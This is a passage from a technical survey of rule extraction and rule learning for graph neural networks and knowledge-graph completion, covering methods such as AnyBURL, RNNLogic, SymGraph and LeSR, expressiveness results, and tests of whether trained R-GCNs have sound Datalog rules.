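| WikiCS | 11,701 | 78 | out of memory |
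| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 84 | out of memory |
| Amazon-ratings | 24,492 | 82 | no formula |
| Questions | 48,921 | 92 | out of memory |
| Minesweeper | 10,000 | 86 | 22 |
| BA-Shapes | 300 | 93 | 30 |

Two other methods that look for typical subgraphs did little better, with fidelities between 47% and 56% when they gave a usable result. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues left out GraphTrail because it needs discrete node labels.

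In all three comparisons, the researchers who ran the tests had designed the winning method. Two of the comparisons also applied the older methods to a task they were not developed for. It still seems safe to conclude that rules over exact subgraphs transfer badly to large graphs with rich node features. The ranking of the newer methods is much less certain, because their rules use different atoms and no one has compared GnnXemplar with Cavalcante and Rocha's method on the same networks.

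### Graphs outside the sample

None of these methods comes with a proof that its rules match the network on graphs beyond those used for fitting and testing. The small LogicXGNN example shows how easily they can differ. Its rule, "some node has exactly two neighbours → class 1", agrees with the network on all four training graphs. Two further graphs break it:

- **A path of three nodes and ten separate edges.** One of the 23 nodes has the value 1 and the others have 0, so the average is about 0.04. The network predicts class 0, but the rule gives class 1.
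- **A star with three arms.** The centre has the value 2 and the three outer nodes have 0, so the average is 0.5. The network predicts class 1, but no node has exactly two neighbours, so the rule gives class 0.

The first failure occurs because the atoms record only whether a kind of node exists, while the network averages over all nodes. More training graphs might improve the tree's approximation, but no finite set of such atoms can express an average over graphs of every size. The failure on the star occurs because the shape of its centre never appeared in training.

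Geng and colleagues guarantee that LogicXGNN's decision tree gives exactly one class for every graph. This rules out contradictory or missing answers, but that class can still differ from the network's. Cavalcante and Rocha say that their global rules have no certificate of sufficiency, even though the minimal sets behind them do. The proof is lost when their tree generalises from individual nodes to rules.

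People who use surrogates can reply that they don't need agreement on every possible graph. If the test graphs are a random sample of those the network will be used on, high fidelity on the test set is good evidence of high fidelity in use. That may be enough for a chemist who screens more molecules of the same kind. The argument is weaker when the new graphs are larger or come from another source, and high fidelity on the test set doesn't rule out disagreement on rare graphs, such as those with all three shapes in BAMultiShapes.

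## The view that the rules should make the predictions themselves

Rules taken from a network can disagree with it, and the methods described so far try to prevent or measure that disagreement. It cannot arise when a system learns rules from the data and predicts with them, because the same rules produce and explain each prediction. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Beyond Message Passing*, although several of them had earlier developed LogicXGNN to fit rules to trained GNNs. They now object that explanations made after training are approximations and often misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

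In link prediction, rule learners have long competed with methods that learn a vector, or embedding, for each entity. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) finds that rule learners offer more assurances and more readable results, while embedding methods emphasize learning more.

### AnyBURL

AnyBURL builds its rules from paths in the knowledge graph. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe the procedure with a person called Ed, who speaks Dutch:

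1. Pick a known fact, such as speaks(ed, dutch), and take a random walk from one of its entities. One walk finds lives(ed, netherlands) and lang(netherlands, dutch).
2. Write the path as a rule about these entities: lives(ed, netherlands) ∧ lang(netherlands, dutch) → speaks(ed, dutch).
3. Replace the entities with variables: lives(x, z) ∧ lang(z, y) → speaks(x, y).
4. Estimate the rule's confidence (how often the head holds when the body does). Discard the rule if its confidence is 0.0001 or less, or if it reproduces fewer than two training facts.

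Walks that don't lead back to Dutch give rules that keep some entities, such as lives(x, netherlands) → speaks(x, dutch). Such rules still work if the graph doesn't record the language of the Netherlands, and their confidence can differ from the average over all countries. AnyBURL repeats the procedure until its time runs out, devoting more effort to the kinds of path that have recently produced the most useful rules.

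Different variables in an AnyBURL rule must stand for different entities. Consider the rule

son(x, z) ∧ son(w, z) ∧ spouse(w, y) → married(x, y)

If x and w can be the same person, the rule often just restates that spouses are married, which inflates its confidence. Meilicke and colleagues tested the restriction on WN18, an older WordNet benchmark. The restriction left only 215 of the 2,004 rules that had passed strict thresholds without it. The share of queries whose correct answer ranked first rose from 73.9% to 93.8%.

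### Combining several rules

Several rules can support the same answer, so a system needs a way to combine them. Suppose the task is to predict Alice's hobby from two rules. The rule friend(x, z) ∧ hobby(z, y) → hobby(x, y) has confidence 0.4, and the same rule with sibling in place of friend has confidence 0.6. Alice has two friends who sing and a brother who skis.

| Method | Skiing | Singing |
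|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Noisy-or | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

AnyBURL uses the highest confidence and predicts skiing. It uses the next-best rule only to break ties. Noisy-or treats the two friends as independent evidence and calculates the chance that at least one of them is right. This can count the same evidence twice. *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* (Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two rules that predict a person's language, one from where the person lives and the other from where the person works. If both apply, the second adds little to the first.

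Taking the highest confidence ignores much of the evidence, but it makes AnyBURL's predictions easy to describe exactly. If a user accepts every fact that scores at least 0.5, AnyBURL predicts a fact exactly when some rule with a confidence of at least 0.5 applies. Those rules, with their inequalities, are therefore a faithful rule set. Replacing sums with maxima made exact extraction possible for Neural-LP for the same reason.

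### RNNLogic

Most rules that a random search finds are of little use. RNNLogic (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator to propose rules and a reasoner to use them. The generator is a small recurrent network that takes the head relation as input and outputs a rule body one relation at a time. The reasoner learns a weight for each rule and scores an answer by adding up the weights over all matching paths, as in the last row of the table.

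The two components improve each other in rounds. The generator proposes a set of rules, and the reasoner adjusts their weights to predict known facts. RNNLogic then rates each rule by the amount it adds to the score of the correct answer, minus the average amount it adds to all candidate answers. Suppose the weights in the hobby example are 0.4 and 0.6, and the correct answer for Alice is singing. The friend rule adds 0.8 to singing and nothing to skiing, so its rating is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The sibling rule adds nothing to singing and 0.6 to skiing, so its rating is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. After a small adjustment for how likely the generator was to propose each rule, the highest-rated rules become training examples for the generator, which then proposes similar rules more often.

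This feedback matters a great deal. When Qu and colleagues trained the generator with a standard reinforcement learning method instead, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on Kinship, a small dataset of family terms, was 0.312 rather than 0.639. MRR is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer, so a correct answer in first place counts as 1 and one in fourth place as 0.25.

### Classifying graphs without message passing

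Geng and colleagues' SymGraph classifies whole graphs with decision trees. It first gives a code to the shape of the graph around each node. It then groups the interchangeable positions in that shape, such as the arms of a star, and counts the features in each group. A decision tree for each shape turns these counts into patterns, such as "this shape, with more than one carbon atom in the outer positions". Finally, SymGraph counts the nodes that match each pattern, and another decision tree predicts the class from those totals. A genetic algorithm chooses how finely to divide each shape into patterns.

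SymGraph can distinguish graphs that ordinary GNNs can't. If nodes have no features, a message-passing network gives the same output for a ring of six nodes as for two separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours, each of which also has two. SymGraph also records whether a node's neighbours are linked to each other, which is true only in the triangles.

Geng and colleagues compared SymGraph with four standard GNNs (GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN) and with LogiX-GIN, a GNN with logical rules built into its layers. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

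| Dataset | Best of the four GNNs | LogiX-GIN | SymGraph, single tree | SymGraph, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 72.3 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 78.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 83.0 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 84.8 |
| NCI1 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 84.7 |
| BBBP | 88.2 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| BAMultiShapes | 95.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 96.7 |

The random forest beats the four GNNs on every dataset in the table, but it isn't a set of rules in the same sense, because it combines the votes of many trees. Geng and colleagues call it a "gray-box" model, which can show which patterns matter overall. The version that predicts with a single readable tree scores 1.1 to 4.4 points below the best GNN on the three sets of molecules, a small loss for a model whose every decision a chemist can follow. Both versions also train quickly. On NCI1, SymGraph took about 380 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about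 1,190 for GIN and 15,800 for LogiX-GIN.

*LearnAD* (Andrews, Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans from 304 people, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease, and represented each brain as a network of 84 regions. A decision tree, a random forest or a GNN first selects the connections that best separate the two groups. FastLAS, a symbolic learner, then looks for the rules with the lowest total penalty, which increases with every condition in a rule and every misclassified person. The rules compare the strength of a connection with a threshold. The best version, which used connections selected by the decision tree, was about as accurate as a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, and slightly less accurate than a random forest or GNN trained on all the connections.

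### Accuracy in link prediction

AnyBURL performs comparably to some neural systems on the usual benchmarks. In the table of MRR below, the AnyBURL figures come from *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026), where AnyBURL ran for an hour. The R-GCN figures come from *Large Language Model-Enhanced Symbolic Reasoning for Knowledge Base Completion* (He, Yu and Wang, 2025), and the rest come from Qu and colleagues.

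| System | How it scores answers | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | Best matching rule | 0.332 | 0.496 |
| RNNLogic | Weighted sum of rules | 0.288 | 0.455 |
| RNNLogic with embeddings | Rules and entity vectors | 0.344 | 0.483 |
| RNNLogic+ | Neural network over rules | 0.299 | 0.489 |
| RNNLogic+ with embeddings | Neural network over rules, and entity vectors | 0.349 | 0.513 |
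| RotatE | Entity vectors | 0.338 | 0.476 |
| R-GCN | GNN | 0.204 | 0.359 |

AnyBURL scores close to RotatE and far above R-GCN on both benchmarks. It also beat R-GCN on the other three datasets that He and colleagues tried. However, R-GCN dates from 2017 and is now a weak baseline.

NBFNet is a harder test of this view. This GNN passes messages outwards from the entity in the query, so its score for an answer depends on how the two entities are connected. Unlike networks that compute the two entities' vectors separately, it can tell Ann's own grandchild from a child in an identical but unrelated family. Anil and colleagues compared it with AnyBURL on 12 benchmarks in which the test graph contains only new entities. NBFNet had the higher MRR on all 12, even though rules that don't name entities should suit this task well.

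Anil and colleagues suspected two weaknesses in AnyBURL. It does not rank answers that no rule supports, and it ignores all but the best rule. To test this, they used NBFNet to rank the unsupported answers. For each supported answer, they collected the facts behind the five most confident rule matches and trained a small GNN called CompGCN to score that evidence. The table gives MRR in per cent, averaged over the four benchmarks from each source.

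| System | Freebase | WordNet | NELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBFNet | 47 | 60 | 44 |
| AnyBURL | 36 | 46 | 41 |
| AnyBURL, with NBFNet ranking the unsupported answers | 40 | 47 | 45 |
| CompGCN over AnyBURL's rule matches | 40 | 59 | 39 |
| Both changes | 44 | 59 | 43 |
| NBFNet, with AnyBURL's supported answers always first | 49 | 62 | 49 |

On WordNet, almost all of the gap came from ignoring weaker evidence. On NELL, whose facts are extracted automatically from text and contain many errors, relying on the best rule worked better than combining rules. In the last row, AnyBURL only divides the answers into supported and unsupported ones. This alone improves NBFNet, which is good evidence that rules add something to a strong GNN. Anil and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that NBFNet learns some spurious patterns. AnyBURL had only ten seconds to learn its rules in these experiments,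 so the comparison may understate what rules can do.

Rules did better in a more recent comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that AnyBURL had a higher MRR than NBFNet on four of six datasets, including FB15k-237 (0.413 against 0.392) and YAGO3-10, a graph of people, places and organisations (0.461 against 0.368). NBFNet did better on WN18RR (0.539 against 0.412). Their rule-based system, GRiD, beat NBFNet by between 11 and 18 points on three small datasets. But Cheng and colleagues divided each dataset at random instead of using the standard test sets. The standard test set for FB15k-237 leaves out pairs of entities that are already linked in the training data. A random division probably brings back some of these pairs, which rules can often predict easily.

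The type of data seems to matter more than any general advantage of rules or networks. *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) presents a GNN that outperformed rule-based methods on FB15k-237, and attributes much of the success of rules to relations that repeat or reverse one another. Rules also depend on links between entities. In tests by He and colleagues on CN100, a commonsense graph with very few links per entity, AnyBURL's MRR was 0.221, compared with 0.317 for RotatE.

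Matching neural accuracy can also take a very large number of rules. In Eiter and colleagues' runs, AnyBURL learned about 6 million rules for FB15k-237. When they kept only 5,338, chosen by how many training facts each rule reproduces, the MRR fell from 0.332 to 0.200. WN18RR needs far fewer rules, and 64 gave an MRR of 0.418, compared with 0.496 for the full set of about 70,000.

### Rules as one part of the score

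Most changes that make rule learners more accurate also weaken the claim that the rules explain the prediction. RNNLogic's weighted sum is the mildest case, because the full list of weights still describes the calculation exactly. But as with DRUM, weak matches add up, so there may be no set of Datalog rules that gives the same predictions, and reading only the top few rules can be misleading. A rule can also have a negative weight, so that another match lowers the answer's score.

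Embeddings add a part to the score that no rule describes. In the stronger version of RNNLogic, each relation rotates an entity's vector. For the path from Alice through a friend to singing, the system rotates Alice's vector once for friend and once for hobby, and the path counts more the closer the result is to the vector for singing. Two hobbies with the same rule matches can therefore get different scores, and a reader can't see why. RNNLogic+ goes further by giving each rule its own vector and passing the combined rule vectors through a neural network. Its strongest version also adds a separate RotatE score.

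Rules still determine which answers these systems consider, because each candidate needs at least one matching rule, but they no longer determine how the answers are ranked. Adding embeddings raised RNNLogic's MRR from 0.639 to 0.722 on Kinship and from 0.745 to 0.842 on UMLS, a small medical graph, so part of its accuracy comes from the embeddings rather than the rules. The CompGCN model that Anil and colleagues trained is easier to check because it receives at most a handful of rule matches, but someone would still have to explain how it weighs them.

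LeSR, built by He and colleagues, uses a large language model to propose if-then rules for each relation from up to 30 small pieces of the graph. If a rule uses a relation name that the graph lacks, LeSR replaces it with the name in the graph that is closest in meaning. LeSR then learns a weight for every rule and adds a RotatE score for cases that the rules don't cover.

With rules from GPT-3.5, LeSR reached an MRR of 0.420 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.319 for AnyBURL and 0.336 for RotatE alone. On WN18RR it scored 0.497, almost the same as AnyBURL. When He and colleagues gave all the WN18RR rules equal weight, the MRR fell only to 0.460. They suggest that the rules were poor and that RotatE contributed more to the predictions, which a user who saw only the rules would not know.

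LeSR's accuracy is also hard to interpret because the published formula, read literally, would lower the scores of the missing facts that link prediction is meant to find. Under that formula, a rule raises an answer's score if the predicted fact is already in the graph and lowers it if the fact is missing. The language models used are now old, so the results give little evidence about the rules a current model would propose.

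Even AnyBURL's predictions don't always come from its rules alone. On FB15k-237, Meilicke and colleagues added a filter that blocks any prediction between two entities that are already linked, because the validation data contain no such pairs. This improved the results by about two points. With the filter, adding a true fact can remove a prediction, which Datalog rules without negation can't describe.

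### A network already in use

Learning rules directly doesn't help someone who needs to understand an existing network. Suppose a bank uses a GNN to assess loan applications, and a rejected applicant asks why. A rule learner trained on the same records might predict repayment just as well, but its rules would describe patterns in the records, or the decisions of a new system that used those rules. They would not show why the GNN rejected the applicant.

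For example, the rule "x has an A-neighbour → P(x)" fits all the training data of the A-and-B network from the start, so a rule learner does not need to include B, although B-neighbours count against P in the network. The same mismatch occurs with real data, where most of the tree-shaped AnyBURL rules that the Oxford researchers checked were unsound for a monotonic GNN trained on the same benchmark.

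LearnAD has the same limit. Andrews and colleagues present it as a way to understand GNNs better, but FastLAS learns from the patients' diagnoses, not from the GNN's predictions. When a GNN selects the connections, the rules show that those connections can separate patients from healthy people, but not how the GNN combines them. One could train FastLAS or AnyBURL on a network's predictions instead, but the result would be another surrogate whose agreement with the network would need testing.

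## Whether ordinary training leaves any rules to recover

Most people who train a GNN leave its weights unrestricted. Whether the trained network has any sound rules depends on what such networks can compute and on which weights training finds. Theorems settle much of what they can compute. The main evidence on which weights training finds is a 2024 study of R-GCN by Morris and colleagues, who found no sound Datalog rule for any network they trained in the usual way, even when very simple rules had generated much of the data.

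### What a suitable choice of weights can compute

A first-order formula with one free variable, such as "x is red and has a blue neighbour", is true or false at each node, so it can serve as a node classifier. In *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) worked out which of these classifiers a GNN can match at every node of every graph.

The answer is those that graded modal logic can express. Its formulas start from node colours and combine them with "not", "and" and "at least N neighbours satisfy φ", where φ is another formula of the same kind. For each such formula, Barceló and colleagues give weights that compute it. Their example is

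Red(x) ∧ ∃y (edge(x, y) ∧ Blue(y))

where ∃y means "there is a y". The network keeps one position in each node's vector for each part of the formula, and every layer applies the same update:

| Position | Meaning | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The node is red | Own value in position 1 |
| 2 | The node is blue | Own value in position 2 |
| 3 | Some neighbour is blue | Sum of the neighbours' values in position 2 |
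| 4 | Positions 1 and 3 both hold | Own position 1 + own position 3 − 1 |

The activation function then raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. A red node with two blue neighbours starts as (1, 0, 0, 0). After one layer it is (1, 0, 1, 0), because the activation function lowers the sum of 2 in position 3 to 1. After two layers it is (1, 0, 1, 1), and the last position gives the answer. A red node without blue neighbours stays at (1, 0, 0, 0). For "at least N neighbours" the update adds a bias of −(N − 1), and for "not" it uses a weight of −1 and a bias of 1.

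This network has a faithful Datalog rule, Red(x) ∧ edge(x, y) ∧ Blue(y) → P(x), so the architecture of an ordinary GNN allows it to compute a rule exactly.

By the same theorem, no ordinary GNN can compute a first-order formula that graded modal logic cannot express. An example is "x is red and there is a green node somewhere in the graph". In a long chain of red nodes, turning the last one green changes the correct answer for the first, but a network with too few layers still gives the first node the same output. Adding a readout, which gives every layer a sum over all the nodes in the graph, removes this limit. Barceló and colleagues prove that networks with readouts can compute every formula of C², the two-variable counting logic that the distillation method of Pluska and colleagues also uses.

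The theorem covers only conditions that first-order logic can define. Sum networks can compute others, and *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) gives the example "x has more p-neighbours than q-neighbours". The A-and-B network from the start of this report makes the same type of comparison, between the number of A-neighbours and half the number of B-neighbours. No finite set of ordinary rules can define such a comparison, even with negation.

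*The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga, 2025) identifies a large class of networks in which this problem cannot arise. An aggregation is k-bounded if it treats more than k identical neighbours as exactly k. Maximum aggregation is 1-bounded, because duplicates never change a maximum. Sum and mean are not bounded for any k. Cuenca Grau and colleagues prove that networks with bounded aggregation compute exactly the formulas of graded modal logic. Networks with 1-bounded aggregation compute exactly the formulas of basic modal logic, which can require that some neighbour satisfies φ but cannot count how many do.

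Like the maximum networks with negative weights, a bounded network can produce only finitely many different vectors. One can therefore write a formula for each kind of neighbourhood the network accepts and join the formulas with "or", whatever the signs of the weights. For networks that use sums, whether this is possible depends on the weights.

### Computing a formula and learning it

That some weights compute a formula does not show that training will find them. Barceló and colleagues' own experiments contain a good illustration. They labelled the nodes of random graphs with three formulas of increasing depth. A node satisfies the first if the number of blue nodes it is not linked to lies within a given range. The second formula replaces "blue nodes" with "nodes that satisfy the first formula", and the third builds on the second in the same way. About half of all nodes satisfied each formula.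 The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a three-layer network with readouts:

| Formula | Training graphs | New graphs of similar size | Larger graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Second | 90.3 | 90.2 | 83.6 |
| Third | 81.7 | 80.2 | 74.8 |

All three formulas belong to C², so some network with readouts computes each of them perfectly, but training did not produce such a network for the second or third. The construction in the proof may need more than three layers, but Barceló and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more layers.

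Perfect accuracy also does not prove that a network has learned the formula. A variant with a single readout in its last layer classified every node correctly for the first formula, both in training and on new graphs of similar size, but its accuracy was 82.5% on larger graphs. It had learned something that agreed with the formula on graphs like those in its training set, and testing on graphs of similar size did not reveal the difference.

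### Sorting a network's outputs by their weights

Finding out whether a trained network has sound rules requires examining its weights. Morris and colleagues do this for sum networks whose weights can be positive or negative. They call each position in a node's vector a channel. A network that is not monotonic as a whole may still have monotonic channels. Each channel in the last layer stands for one predicate, so the network may have sound rules for the predicates whose channels are monotonic.

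The simplest test is to look for **safe** channels, which no negative weight can affect. All channels in the network's input are safe. A channel in a later layer is safe if all its weights are non-negative and it gives zero weight to every unsafe channel in the previous layer. Suppose a layer uses only the node's own vector, and only the third of the four channels in the previous layer is unsafe. The weights (1, 0, 0, 2) then give a safe channel. The weights (1, 0, 1, 4) do not, because the unsafe channel has a nonzero weight, and neither do (−8, −1, 0, −2), because some of them are negative.

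This test is too cautious, because two negative weights can cancel out. A finer classification sorts channels by how their values change as facts are added to the input. An increasing channel never falls, a decreasing channel never rises, and a stable channel never changes. Suppose the four input channels are increasing, undetermined, decreasing and stable, in that order. The weights (1, 0, −1, −2) then give an increasing channel, because the negative weight on the decreasing channel means that a fall in its value raises the result. The weights (1, 0, 1, 2) give an undetermined channel, because added facts can raise the result through the first input and lower it through the third.

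The cancellation works only within a node's own vector. In a sum over neighbours, a new fact may lower existing neighbours' values but may also add a neighbour with its own value, so the total could rise or fall.

The soundness check for monotonic networks still works for increasing and stable channels. The remaining channels may or may not have sound rules, and Morris and colleagues can prove that many have none.

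### Adding neighbours until the prediction flips

A channel is **unbounded** if extra nodes can push its value down without limit. To test for this, we choose a set of labels and one relation for each layer. We multiply the labels by the first relation's neighbour weights, replace negative results with zero, multiply by the next relation's neighbour weights, and continue to the last layer. If the channel's final number is negative for at least one choice of labels and relations, the channel is unbounded. Morris and colleagues prove that every Datalog rule with that channel's predicate in the head is then unsound. Their theorem assumes ReLU in all layers before the last and excludes networks that predict everything regardless of the input.

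A two-layer example shows how the proof works. The first layer counts each node's A-neighbours and B-neighbours. The second computes

score(x) = 5 × (A-neighbours of x) − 0.1 × (B-neighbours of x's neighbours)

and predicts P(x) if the score is at least 1. Someone proposes the rule edge(x, y) ∧ A(y) → P(x). The counterexample takes four steps:

1. Turn the rule's body into the facts edge(a, c) and A(c). The score of a is 5, so the network predicts P(a).
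2. Add a new node b and the fact edge(a, b).
3. Add d new nodes labelled B, each with an edge from b. The score of a is now 5 − 0.1 × d.
4. Increase d until the score is below 1, which happens at d = 41.

The body facts are still there, so the rule still derives P(a), but the network no longer predicts it. As in the A-and-B network, a longer body only postpones the failure.

A channel can avoid being unbounded only if every choice of labels and relations gives a result of zero or more. The WordNet data with planted rules have 11 relations, and the pair-node encoding has four kinds of edge, so a two-layer network allows 2¹¹ × 4² = 32,768 choices. Morris and colleagues tried 1,000 of them at random. One negative result proves that a channel is unbounded, but if all 1,000 results are non-negative, the channel could still be unbounded. Even so, the method proved that at least 94% of output channels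 on every dataset were unbounded, increasing or stable.

### Data with known rules

On an ordinary benchmark, nobody knows which rules a network ought to learn. LogInfer, a framework published in 2023, gets around this by planting rules. It applies chosen rules to an existing knowledge graph and adds the facts they derive. Morris and colleagues used two of its patterns and added the last two in this table:

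| Pattern | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | R(x, y) → S(x, y) |
| Symmetry | R(x, y) → R(y, x) |
| Cup | R(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) ∧ T(w, x) → P(x, y) |
| Hierarchy with exceptions | R(x, y) ∧ not S(y, z) → T(x, y) |

One could read the last pattern as a rule that anyone who works at a company is employed by it, unless the company has a closing date. Two other datasets, called "superhier", contain many more consequences of hierarchy rules, to make those rules as easy as possible to learn.

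The networks had two layers and used the pair-node encoding. For each dataset, Morris and colleagues hid 10% of the enriched data and trained the network to predict it from the rest. For each true fact, they made a false one by changing its predicate. Changing an entity would have made the task too easy, because the encoding would have ruled out most of the false facts. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and compared ordinary R-GCN with a version whose negative weights they set to zero after every training step.

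The table shows, in per cent, test accuracy and the share of planted rules that were sound for the non-negative version. No planted rules were sound for ordinary R-GCN on any dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Planted rules sound, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 98.87 | 98.75 | 100 |
| WN-sym | 98.95 | 100 | 100 |
| WN-superhier | 99.66 | 99.67 | 98 |
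| FB-hier | 92.21 | 97.47 | 54 |
| FB-sym | 94.03 | 98.11 | 91 |
| FB-superhier | 98.87 | 99.67 | 52 |

Every output channel of every ordinary network was unbounded, so these networks had no sound Datalog rules, planted or otherwise. The contrast is clearest on WN-superhier, where the two versions differ by 0.01 points in accuracy, but the ordinary one has none of the planted rules and the other has almost all of them. Test accuracy is therefore a very poor guide to whether a network has sound rules.

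The ordinary networks fitted the training data much more closely. On WN-superhier, their training loss was about 21,000, against 109,000 for the non-negative version. They still did slightly worse on the test data in five of the six cases. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the non-negative restriction, which suits data made by rules without exceptions.

Non-negative weights make sound rules possible but do not guarantee that the network learns the right ones. On FB-hier, the non-negative version was over 97% accurate, yet 46% of the planted rules failed for it because the rule's body alone did not bring the score up to the threshold. The network presumably relied on other facts that usually accompanied the body in the training data.

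### The price of sound rules when data have exceptions

Two further datasets mix rules that have exceptions with rules that have none. An ordinary network can learn something from these datasets that a monotonic one cannot, so Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise. After each pass through the training data, they set the weights smallest in magnitude to zero until more than a chosen share of the output channels was increasing or stable. They tried shares of 0%, 25% and 50%. Even the 0% setting requires at least one such channel.

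The results for the two WordNet mixtures are below, in per cent. "Rules sound" counts only planted rules without exceptions.

| Training | WN-hier_nmhier, accuracy | WN-hier_nmhier, rules sound | WN-cup_nmhier, accuracy | WN-cup_nmhier, rules sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 0 | 83.32 | 0 |
| Clamped, over 0% | 79.48 | 0 | 77.22 | 0 |
| Clamped, over 25% | 71.13 | 8 | 71.16 | 10 |
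| Clamped, over 50% | 69.59 | 30 | 66.8 | 34 |
| Non-negative | 66.87 | 52 | 62.74 | 50 |

Morris and colleagues rightly describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but the early losses in accuracy bring little interpretability. On WN-hier_nmhier, freeing one of the 11 output channels lowers accuracy by almost ten points and makes no planted rule sound. Going from the 50% setting to fully non-negative weights lowers accuracy by less than three points and raises the share of planted rules that are sound by 22 points. Clamping probably lowers accuracy so much at first because it deletes every small weight in the network, including those that the other channels need.

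Some of the accuracy is lost because the test is hard. For WN-hier_nmhier, Morris and colleagues chose false facts to which the exception applies, to penalize models that learn the rule without its exception. A monotonic model is bound to do badly on these, so the size of the loss depends on how many the test contains, and real data may contain fewer. On WN-cup_nmhier, the non-negative network accepted 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of the facts it accepted were true, as one would expect if it had learned the rules but missed their exceptions.

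On standard benchmarks without planted rules, the trade-off almost disappears. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the number of sound rules with one body atom:

| Training | NELL, accuracy | NELL, rules | WordNet, accuracy | WordNet, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.4 | 0 | 94.0 | 0 |
| Clamped, over 0% | 61.2 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Clamped, over 25% | 67.4 | 6 | 94.1 | 3 |
| Clamped, over 50% | 71.5 | 9 | 95.2 | 3 |
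| Non-negative | 91.9 | 26 | 95.2 | 7 |

The jump on NELL is hard to interpret because the pair-node encoding covers few of the facts in the validation data, so Morris and colleagues had little information for choosing a threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no threshold, fell slightly as the restrictions tightened, from 0.080 to 0.074 on NELL and from 0.120 to 0.114 on WordNet. The restrictions therefore seem to reduce performance only slightly on these benchmarks.

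The share of monotonic channels also overstates what clamping achieves. A stable output channel has no connection to the input, because under the definitions all input channels are increasing and a stable channel can depend only on other stable ones. It therefore has the same value at every node of every graph. If that value is above the threshold, every rule for the predicate is sound, and if it is below, none is. On the WordNet benchmark, the 50% setting made 40% of the output channels stable and only 16% increasing, so most of the channels it made monotonic had no connection to the input.

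### Is this the R-GCN that people use?

The tested networks differ from typical R-GCN models in how they combine neighbours' values, and this matters for the proof. The original R-GCN can divide each sum over neighbours by a normalising number, such as the count of neighbours along that relation, which turns the sum into a mean. Morris and colleagues fix this number at 1. Their counterexample depends on a total that grows with every added node. With a mean, b in the example with 41 extra nodes would pass on the value 1 whether it had one B-neighbour or 41. The theorem therefore doesn't cover R-GCN models that average. In 2025 Morris and Horrocks extracted sound rules from mean networks, but only from ones with non-negative weights.

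R-GCN also normally predicts links with a scoring function, which the 2024 study left for later work. Morris and colleagues addressed scoring functions in 2025, with guarantees for monotonic models. Neither result shows what happens in an unrestricted R-GCN with averaging and a scoring function, a combination practitioners are quite likely to have.

The theorem allows any graph with the right kinds of labels and edges as a counterexample. In the experiments, however, the network reads graphs of pair nodes, and many graphs with the right labels and edges don't encode any set of facts. For example, a pair node has exactly one first member, so a counterexample that gives it two refutes a rule about the inner network, but not necessarily the corresponding rule about facts such as parent(ann, bob). Negative weights can still build up in graphs that do encode facts, because an entity can belong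 to any number of pairs. The conclusion therefore probably holds for most predicates, but the theorem alone doesn't prove it for the whole link predictor.

### Unrealistic graphs and weaker guarantees

A user may object that the counterexample graphs will never occur in practice. The added nodes can have any combination of labels, including ones that never occur together, such as person and city, and there can be very many of them. If a rule fails only when 10,000 such nodes are added, it is as good as sound for most purposes. Morris and colleagues do not report how many added nodes a counterexample would need for their trained networks.

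A rule is either sound or unsound, and a neighbour weight of −0.001 in the wrong place can make it unsound just as a weight of −5 can. Ordinary training starts from random weights and does nothing to ensure that every negative one is removed. Finding no sound rules therefore doesn't show whether a network follows a planted rule almost everywhere or has learned something quite different. Measuring how many extra neighbours it takes to break each planted rule would be more informative.

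However, large neighbourhoods are normal in knowledge graphs, where a country or a common occupation can have thousands of links. Someone who wants to use rules on unseen data would need some reason to think these entities are harmless. The objection is much stronger for molecules, where an atom has only a few bonds.

A limit on the number of neighbours would in fact change the answer. Suppose that no node in the A-and-B network has more than four neighbours, and that no node has both labels. A node with two A-neighbours can then have at most two B-neighbours, so its score is at least 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The rule

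edge(x, y) ∧ edge(x, z) ∧ A(y) ∧ A(z) ∧ y ≠ z → P(x)

is unsound in general but sound on all graphs of this kind. This is still a proof about infinitely many graphs, and a much stronger guarantee than agreement on a test set.

The theorem by Cuenca Grau and colleagues also covers ordinary GNNs on graphs where no node has more than k neighbours. A sum then never receives more than k identical values, so it behaves like a k-bounded aggregation. If these graphs have only one kind of edge, every ordinary GNN has an exact description in graded modal logic, whatever its weights. However, the description may be impractical to write down. With a single label and at most four neighbours, their upper bound on the number of different vectors is 50 after one layer and about 4 × 10³⁶ after two.

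Morris and colleagues suggest relaxed definitions of soundness as future work, and so do Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, who want rule sets that are easier to read but have weaker guarantees. A limit on the number of neighbours, or on which labels can occur together, seems a good place to start because a user can check whether new data satisfy it.

### Rules with negation

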